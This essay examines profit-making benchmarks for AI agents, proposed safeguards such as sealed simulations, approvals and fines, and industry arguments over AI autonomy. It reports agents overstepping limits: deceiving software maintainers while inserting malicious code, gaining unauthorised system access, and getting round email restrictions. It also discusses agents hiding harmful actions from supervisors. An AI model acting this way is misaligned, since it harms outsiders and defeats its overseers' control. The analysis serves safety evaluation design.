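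This defence of the GPT-4 test is convincing, but it works only if the model has at least as much freedom after release as it does in the test. A developer who builds an agent specially for the modern Turing test and gives it $100,000 creates a danger that customers might never have faced otherwise. Andon Labs can use the defence more easily because it already lets people hand their businesses to agents.

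The critics had a stronger case about supervision. A supervisor can block a harmful action only after recognising it as harmful, which becomes harder as models become more capable. ARC's evaluation team accepted this in *Managing risks of our own work*, a note about its later pilot, where it wrote that an agent might disguise a harmful action as a routine one. The pilot's supervision was adequate partly because, by the team's own account, its agents weren't capable enough to do this.

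### How an evaluation can do harm

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue that developers need to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, but they also list ways these evaluations could backfire. They count earning money independently as part of "self-proliferation" and warn that a badly managed test of that ability could "end in actual proliferation".

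Publishing the results can also spread a dangerous ability. Shevlane and colleagues cite the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Imitators can also train their own models on the test materials.

Auto-GPT's developer told ARC's evaluation team that a description of its GPT-4 tests had inspired him, and Suleyman later cited Auto-GPT as a sign that money-making AI was close. The team thought a similar program would have appeared soon anyway. Even so, it left complete transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses out of its next report, although its best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk overall.

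Shevlane and colleagues also worry that a developer who learns it is falling behind may cut back on safety to catch up. They suggest that developers tell each other only when a model passes a high threshold, and share more after its release. A public profit leaderboard instead shows every developer exactly how far behind it is.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at AISI, the British government institute behind RepliBench, acted against people and organisations outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network and had live internet access to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the limits of its task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI says no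 real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nearly all of this came from one model, Claude Mythos 5, which took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Such actions were therefore not rare for that model under those conditions.

The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break limits, although some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed. This is a concern for Suleyman's test, because its target is nearly impossible to reach by ordinary means.

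The incident also exposes a gap in ARC's defence from 2023. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had good reason to do this, since it wanted to see the most that the models could do, but the public could not use the models in that form. AISI therefore couldn't argue that releasing the models would have exposed the public to the same danger anyway.

AISI can cut a hacking test off from the internet and still learn a lot. A test in which an agent runs a real business can't be isolated this way, because the business has to deal with outsiders. Testers therefore have to decide which outsiders the agent may reach, and on what terms.

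### Limits on money, payments and computing

The simplest protection is to run the test in a simulation, as long as it is isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. If the isolation fails, an agent that believes everyone it meets is invented has less reason to be careful.

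Sealing a test also makes it less realistic. Irregular, a company that runs evaluations, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access may let models get past containment but is sometimes critical for realism. In a sealed profit test, the tester can't learn whether real people would buy anything, and models that notice the simulation may behave differently.

A tester who wants real customers can cap the agent's funds. This limits how much the agent can lose, but not how many people it can annoy, since email costs almost nothing. (The Bottleneck Labs agents, with $300 each, sent thousands of emails.) A cap on starting funds also doesn't stop a successful agent from building up a large balance, but the tester can prevent this by regularly moving profits to an account the agent can't spend from.

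Withdrawing the profits makes Suleyman's target much harder to reach. An agent that reinvests everything can reach it in six months by growing 47% a month. If the tester withdraws the profit each month, the agent has to earn $150,000 a month on a fixed $100,000, a monthly return of 150%. A fairer target would be about $280,000 in total profit, which is what an agent earning 47% a month would make without reinvesting. But the tester would then not learn whether the agent can manage a growing business.

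Requiring human approval for payments and contracts gives testers a chance to stop harm before it happens. Barnes explained why this matters in Asterisk's interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, saying that most technologies can do only limited damage because a person has to decide when to use them, while an agent that seeks power without a person involved has no such limit.

An approver who checked only payments would have missed much of the misconduct so far. The agents that billed strangers were requesting money rather than spending it, and the AISI incident didn't depend on payments. The approver also has to check invoices, new accounts and first messages to strangers. ARC's evaluation team approved every action its agents took in a web browser, but elsewhere it sometimes let several routine steps run together.

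Even a careful approver will miss things over several months. If the approver catches 99% of harmful actions and the agent attempts 50, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Approvals also slow the agent down, which could lose it sales if customers expect an answer at night.

Testers can also deny the agent control over its computing resources. They run the model themselves, keep its parameters out of the agent's reach, and block it from renting servers or buying access to other models. This lets the agent earn money without letting it use the money to run more copies of itself, and testers can still deduct the cost of computing when they calculate its profit. The agent can't start some software businesses under this rule, and testers won't learn whether it could arrange its own computing, but these seem like small losses for a test of business skill.

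### Testing one skill at a time

A tester can also test parts of a business separately instead of running a whole one. An agent might negotiate with an actor who plays a supplier, choose stock using old sales records, and build a shop that never opens. Nobody outside the test has to deal with the agent, and the tester can learn which parts would work without assembling a working system that makes money.

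METR takes a similar approach in a set of tasks meant to isolate abilities such as reasoning, exploring and recovering from errors. It admits that the tasks are not closely tied to particular dangers, and that its methods can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. Businesses also fail because of how their parts interact. The agent that ran the Stockholm café could order supplies perfectly well, and would probably have scored well on a test of ordering alone, but it lost track of what it had ordered earlier.

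### Making deception cost more than it earns

Conduct rules set out what the agent may not do, and penalties lower its score for breaking them. Explicit rules seem worth having, because AISI's agents had no specific instruction against deceiving outsiders. The penalties work better the more misconduct the tester can prove.

In a made-up example, two agents run the same simulated business, and each deception earns an agent $100. One agent deceives people twice and the other does so 40 times. The tester can prove half of the deceptions and fines the agent $150 for each one it can prove, which is more than the deception earned.

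| | Candid agent | Bluffing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before fines | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Deceptions | 2 | 40 |
| Proven deceptions | 1 | 20 |
| Fines | $150 | $3,000 |
| Final score | $7,850 | $7,000 |

The fines reverse the ranking, so a developer choosing between the two agents would now keep the candid one. But the bluffing agent still gained $1,000 by deceiving people, since it would have made only $6,000 without its deceptions. Each deception earns $100 and costs an average of $75 in fines, because the tester proves only half of them. Training a model on this score would therefore still favour deception.

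To make deception unprofitable, the fine must exceed the gain from each deception divided by the chance that the tester can prove it. Here the gain is $100 and the chance is 0.5, so the fine must exceed $200. If the tester could prove only one deception in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1,000. With the fine still at $150, the bluffing agent would then be fined for four deceptions, finish with $9,400, and rank first again.

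The larger the fine, the more harm a judge's mistake does. The AI judges in Li and colleagues' email study often disagreed about which emails were misaligned, and a $1,000 fine could make an agent lose its place over one disputed email. A person should therefore check each accusation before the tester deducts anything.

The tester also has to decide what counts as proof, and the agent's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its intent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated AISI's test in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.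 A profit test could follow this advice by fining the agent for any false statement it had the means to check, whatever reasoning it gives, which would also discourage carelessness.

### Keeping scores out of training, and knowing when to stop

A developer can promise not to train on the test's scores. This doesn't make the test less realistic, but the test may then underestimate what a less scrupulous developer could get from the same model by training it in business. The developer also has to promise not to use the scores to choose between versions of a model. Shevlane and colleagues point out that just rejecting models that fail a safety evaluation exerts some selection pressure, and could eventually favour training methods that produce models which only appear safe. They suggest keeping some evaluations private. For a profit test, an outside evaluator could keep the market and its suppliers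 secret, so that the developer couldn't train on them even by accident.

Stopping rules are useful only if somebody notices the problem in time. AISI ended every run within about an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. AISI had general security monitoring, but no monitoring designed to track the test as it ran. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

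In ARC's pilot, researchers had to stop a run if the agent was about to deal with a person who hadn't consented. A test with a real shop can't use that rule, because the run would have to stop before the first sale. A tester could instead stop the agent if it lies about its identity, tries to obtain computing power, or looks for a way around a limit, as the Bottleneck Labs agents did when they used invoices to get past email restrictions. The tester should also set a profit level at which the run pauses for review, even if that means not learning whether the agent would have reached a million.

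Stopping a business can itself hurt people who have paid for goods or are owed wages. The tester needs to set aside money for refunds and bills before the test begins, and to have a person ready to take over the business.

### Which objections the safeguards meet

The table shows whether each safeguard addresses each of the four objections to profit tests. "Partly" means that the safeguard reduces the problem but leaves a substantial part of it.

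| Safeguard | Harm to outsiders | Dangerous skill | Selection for misconduct | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed simulation | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Capped funds | Partly | No | No | No |
| Human approval | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| No access to its own computing | Partly | No | No | No |
| Testing single skills | Yes, if staged | Partly | No | Partly |
| Conduct rules and penalties | Partly | No | Partly | No |
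| No training or choosing by score | No | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Agreed stopping rules | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

Most of these safeguards control the agent during the test, while the objection about dangerous skill concerns the models developers have afterwards. Keeping scores out of training helps most with that objection, but it binds only the developers who agree to it. None of the safeguards fully answers the imitation objection, because an imitator can copy the idea without the precautions. To address that objection, the tester would have to limit what it publishes, as ARC's evaluation team did, which makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

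### Does a safe test still measure autonomy?

One objection to these precautions is that they remove the autonomy Suleyman wants to measure. If a person has to approve every payment, the agent hasn't really run the business by itself.

This objection conflates making decisions without help with acting when nobody can intervene. Making good decisions without help depends on the agent's skill, but the tester decides whether anyone can intervene. An approver who can only accept or reject proposals leaves the business decisions to the agent.

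Rejections can still help the agent's score by blocking its mistakes, as with the MacBooks that one of Andon Labs' agents agreed to sell for $5. The tester can correct for this by scoring a rejected deal as if it had gone through. If the agent agrees to sell a $1,000 laptop for $5 and the approver blocks the sale, the tester still deducts $995.

The objection is right that a supervised test can't show how the agent would behave if it knew nobody was watching. An agent may treat customers well because it expects the approver to check. AISI (2026) concluded from its own incident that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That rules out removing supervision from a live business, but a tester can remove it in a sealed simulation, though the answer will be less certain.

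## Industry arguments against highly autonomous AI, and whether they conflict with the test

Critics of the modern Turing test can quote its inventor, Suleyman, against it. In November 2025, he wrote that Microsoft AI would build very capable systems with deliberately limited autonomy. Two months later, he again asked whether an agent could turn $100,000 into $1 million. Other AI leaders also call for human control while their companies sell autonomous agents.

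### The essay on humanist superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every task. In his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman argues that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. Developers would have to contain it, by securing and controlling it, and align it, so that it "cares" enough about people not to harm them. They would have to keep doing both forever, because the system would keep improving. Every other lab, start-up and government would have to succeed too. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer".

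He proposes building "humanist superintelligence" instead, meaning very capable AI that stays subordinate to people. He rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" in favour of systems built for specific domains, with "real restrictions on autonomy". His main example is Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, which solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors manage about 20% at best. He thinks specialised systems like this are easier to contain.

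Specialising a system and limiting its autonomy are separate restrictions, though the essay mostly treats them together. A diagnostic system can outperform every doctor while a doctor still makes each decision. A program that only trades shares is highly specialised but could trade all day without human approval. The modern Turing test conflicts with both restrictions because the agent has to design products, negotiate and advertise with little oversight.

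Suleyman doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much, and his wording varies. In a version for Project Syndicate, republished as *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI systems* (2025), he wants to avoid an entity with "total autonomy". That is a much weaker limit, because an agent that needs a person to open its bank account could still be highly autonomous without having total autonomy.

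He has also called superintelligence an "anti-goal" because he thinks it would be very hard to contain or align, according to Briefly's *Microsoft AI CEO calls artificial superintelligence an 'anti-goal'*. He heads a team named after superintelligence, so presumably he meant the unlimited kind.

### Did he change his mind?

Suleyman evidently held both views at once and saw no conflict between them. The essay appeared on 6 November 2025. In December, he was still predicting on a podcast that agents would pass his test, according to the notes in *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). The episode's published description, *Mustafa Suleyman* (2025), lists a chapter on economic benchmarks for agents and, about 19 minutes later, one on alignment and containment. He restated the test on 6 January 2026.

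### The apparent contradiction

The case against him combines three claims:

- An agent passes the test by succeeding with little oversight.
- The most capable AI should have restricted autonomy.
- Developers build towards the tests that prominent people promote.

If all three are true, Suleyman is encouraging the kind of AI he argues against. The first two are compatible on their own, just as a doctor can measure blood pressure without wanting it to be high. The conflict depends on the third, which is premise 1 of the selection argument and has only modest support so far.

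Suleyman's position in the industry makes the third claim more plausible in his case. Telecom Live presented the restated test as a challenge to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, and other chief executives "betting big on AI Agents". A company challenged this way is more likely to try to pass the test than to slow down.

The Project Syndicate article also contains a different "simple test" for a technology, which is whether it improves human life and clearly works in the service of people. An agent could fail this test while passing the money-making test, for instance by buying up concert tickets and reselling them at a large mark-up where that is legal. The diagnostic test from Suleyman's own company would be a better model for a benchmark that fits his philosophy, because it measures something people plainly want and a system can do well on it without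 controlling anything.

### Is the test a warning?

Suleyman could answer that the test is a danger sign, as his 2023 call for a pause suggests. In the essay, he also worries that developers of less safe models may move faster and let their models "operate more freely". If he expects his rivals to do this, he has a further reason to want an early sign of their progress.

This explains why a person with his views might want the test to exist. It fits less well with how he talks about the test, because people don't usually describe a danger sign as the next big milestone. He also sounds pleased rather than worried in his other predictions about agents. When Bloomberg (2025) asked whether people could be using an autonomous agent to buy their Christmas presents within a year, he was "pretty certain" they would.

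Microsoft could make this explanation much more convincing by promising not to enter its own agent in the test, or to enter one only in a simulation. Without such a promise, an employee who reads both the essay and the January post could reasonably conclude that their boss would be pleased if an agent passed.

### Are approvals and the law enough of a limit?

Another possible answer is that the agent in the test was never very autonomous. In the 2023 version, a person opens the bank account, signs documents and gives approval at various points.

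But a person has to handle bank accounts and signatures because an AI generally can't be a party to a contract, so the test would involve a person even if nobody cared about safety. Readers also seem to have understood the test to be about autonomy. Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* describes machines that "autonomously" make the million.

The word "legally", added in 2026, restricts what the agent does but not how independently it does it. An agent can obey every law without consulting anyone. Its lawful actions can also make it hard to stop. Suppose it signs a two-year lease, hires five people and takes deposits from 300 customers. Its owner can still switch it off, but would then owe rent, wages and refunds, and might delay for a week when it would have been better to switch it off within an hour.

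These limits therefore satisfy the Project Syndicate article, which rules out only total autonomy, but they satisfy the essay only if the approver has real power to refuse and uses it on decisions that could do harm.

### Does it matter who sets the goal?

In the modern Turing test, a person gives the agent its goal. In the Project Syndicate article, Suleyman objects to a system that could "run away with itself for whatever purpose it might eventually arrive at". On this view, an AI that runs a shop for its owner is a tool, unlike the AI to avoid, which chooses its own purposes.

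This argument has some merit. A person who sets an AI's goal is responsible for it and can change it. An AI that invented its own purposes might have no reason to accept a correction.

However, a one-line instruction to make a million dollars leaves nearly every other goal to the agent. It decides what to sell, whom to contact, and whether to start a second business. Instrumental convergence also applies to agents whose goals are set by someone else, such as Omohundro's chess robot.

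On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host and the physicist Anthony Aguirre discussed almost exactly this case. The host imagined connecting a current model to his email and bank account, telling it to find a way to make him money, and going to sleep. Aguirre argues more broadly that control becomes harder as the gap in speed, size and complexity between an AI and its overseers grows. Someone who wakes up to find that the AI has sent 2,000 emails has this problem even though they alone chose the goal.

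His "anti-goal" remark doesn't support this answer either, because he objected to AI that reasons far beyond human ability, whoever sets its goals.

### Is it about an earlier stage?

Suleyman's best answer is probably that the test and the essay concern different systems. He places artificial capable intelligence before general intelligence, while the essay is about superintelligence. He worries most about a system that keeps making itself smarter. An agent could make a million dollars selling mugs without improving itself, and its developer could keep its parameters fixed throughout.

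This removes the direct contradiction, because a person can consistently want to allow a fairly autonomous AI shopkeeper but not a fairly autonomous superintelligence.

The answer is weaker as a guide to what developers should do now. Suleyman describes the test as a step toward general intelligence, so the companies that pass it will be best placed to build what comes next. They will already have trained models to work for months without help, and their customers will be used to this autonomy. He doesn't explain how a developer would build it up at one stage and restrict it at the next.

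The time between the stages may also be short. He expects an AI to pass the test around 2027, and Microsoft expects superintelligent systems to surpass people at most tasks within the next decade, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

Together, his answers show that he does not contradict himself, but the test is still in tension with the essay because it does not reward restraint. A developer who restricted its agent as the essay advises would be less likely to pass than one who ignored that advice.

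### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft has since written some of these limits down. In September 2026, it published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts. The code would require Microsoft's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any breach of conduct as a failure (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The code also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

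The rule that a breach counts as a failure would change the modern Turing test considerably. Suppose an agent has $990,000 on the last day and can get the remaining $10,000 only by misleading a customer. If the tester looks only at the bank balance, the agent has to mislead the customer to pass. Under the draft code, misleading the customer is a failure, and the agent should accept falling short of $1 million.

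That standard would be hard for current agents to meet. About three-quarters of the simulated businesses in Li and colleagues' email study would have failed it, though the cause may often have been carelessness.

The code also covers AI short of superintelligence, which weakens Suleyman's answer about stages. If Microsoft thinks its ordinary models should put human control above finishing a task, the same reasoning applies to a model that runs a shop.

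The code also applies only to models Microsoft makes, not to other companies' models that it hosts for customers, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. A customer could therefore give a hosted model $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million, and the code would not apply.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related argument in October 2026. He compared an advanced model to a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*).

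Nadella's rule is easier to reconcile with the test than the essay is, because it doesn't limit how long an agent works alone. To follow it, the owner needs only a reliable way to stop the agent and freeze its account. His comparison suggests further limits, though. A company that hires a new buyer normally sets a spending limit and has someone else approve large payments, even if it trusts the buyer completely. It doesn't normally give the buyer $100,000 and wait three months to check the results.

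### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, go further than Microsoft. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They sort systems into levels. At the lowest, a model processes text but doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses between options, uses tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes new code and runs it without being held to limits people set in advance.

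They don't oppose all agents, and think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. People checked the report against other warning systems and found the mistake. A fully automatic response could have started a war.

The levels are a fairly rough guide to danger, because an agent's access seems to matter at least as much as how it works. As of late 2026, coding agents write and run programs all day, often in a restricted environment where they can break very little. An agent that can't write code but can send payments and email strangers may do more harm.

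The real-money trials weakly support the main claim of these industry arguments, since the Bottleneck Labs agents had far fewer rules than those in Make Me a Million-Bench and behaved worse.

### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI leaders publicly debated a larger version of the same question. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency to AI* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI head, opposed a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

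Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between AI that governs society, which he called "a terrible idea", and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*). His view of these tasks was mixed, but he thought giving AI more agency was "clearly desirable in many cases" (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*).

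The modern Turing test is permitted under Amodei's distinction, since running one online shop is a task and the shop remains subject to the law. But the distinction becomes less clear as the business grows. The agent running Andon Labs' San Francisco shop hired staff, which gave it some power over people's working lives. Suleyman listed lobbying among the things a capable AI could do for a company, and he thought it might also help to win elections. Lobbying and election work are tasks too, but they affect who governs and how.

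The number of AI-run businesses also matters. Customers can avoid a single AI-run shop, but if AI systems run most of the shops in a town, they jointly set prices and wages for everybody, although each is only completing a task. Mills notes that Amodei himself has described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from people's own.

Amodei also accepted that society might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI. That limit would be hard to keep, since Claude was already writing over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). His acceptance of such a limit also suggests that he is less worried about an agent running a shop than about one working inside an AI company, which is the case Anthropic's safety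 policy now focuses on.

He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control" for commercial and political reasons, and Constantin reports that Suleyman agreed with him. The complaint is fair, because a company can claim human control whether a person approves every payment or can only switch the agent off. It also applies to humanist superintelligence until Microsoft specifies which decisions people will still make.

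### The case for letting agents work alone

Many people in the industry see autonomy as the point of an agent. Microsoft is moving from operating systems and apps towards agents and companions, according to the notes on Suleyman's podcast appearance. Andon Labs rents out agents that can run a whole business, and Running Unattended sells a guide to doing the same. Their customers want agents to save them work, which an agent that keeps asking questions doesn't do.

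Supervising an agent can easily take as much time as the agent saves. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes six hours and forty minutes, which is nearly a full-time job. Checking only the 20 actions that involve payments, contracts or new contacts takes forty minutes. Whether a limit on autonomy makes an agent useless therefore depends on which actions a person has to check.

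Suleyman's essay is somewhat inconsistent about how much is lost by restricting AI systems. He hopes that restricted systems will provide "almost all the benefits of AI", but he also warns that unrestricted ones may develop faster. If restrictions sacrificed almost nothing, careless developers would gain little by ignoring them. Restrictions probably do have drawbacks, and a company that accepts them alone will probably lose some customers to one that doesn't. Suleyman concludes that companies and governments have to coordinate, which seems right. A public contest to make the most money with the least oversight makes coordination harder.

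Mills attributes a safety argument for autonomy to people at Anthropic. Once driverless cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, people who insist on driving put others at risk. Similarly, an AI manager might eventually cheat fewer customers and make fewer dangerous mistakes than a human one, and requiring a tired or greedy owner's approval would then make things worse.

This is a good argument, but it depends on evidence that is much harder to get for businesses than for cars. If agents run *n* businesses without a serious incident, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one business in 1,000 causes serious harm, testers would need about 3,000 clean runs. At three months each, those runs add up to 750 years of trading, and testers would have to check every run for harm that customers hadn't noticed. A fleet of cars can build up a comparable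 record far more quickly, and it is much easier to detect a crash than to find out that a supplier was misled.

Developers could collect this evidence faster by starting with one kind of business, such as vending machines, and removing approvals as the record improved. This would also be close to the domain-specific approach in Suleyman's essay. But a good record with vending machines would justify more freedom only for agents that run vending machines, and the modern Turing test lets an agent choose any business, including one that no agent has run before.
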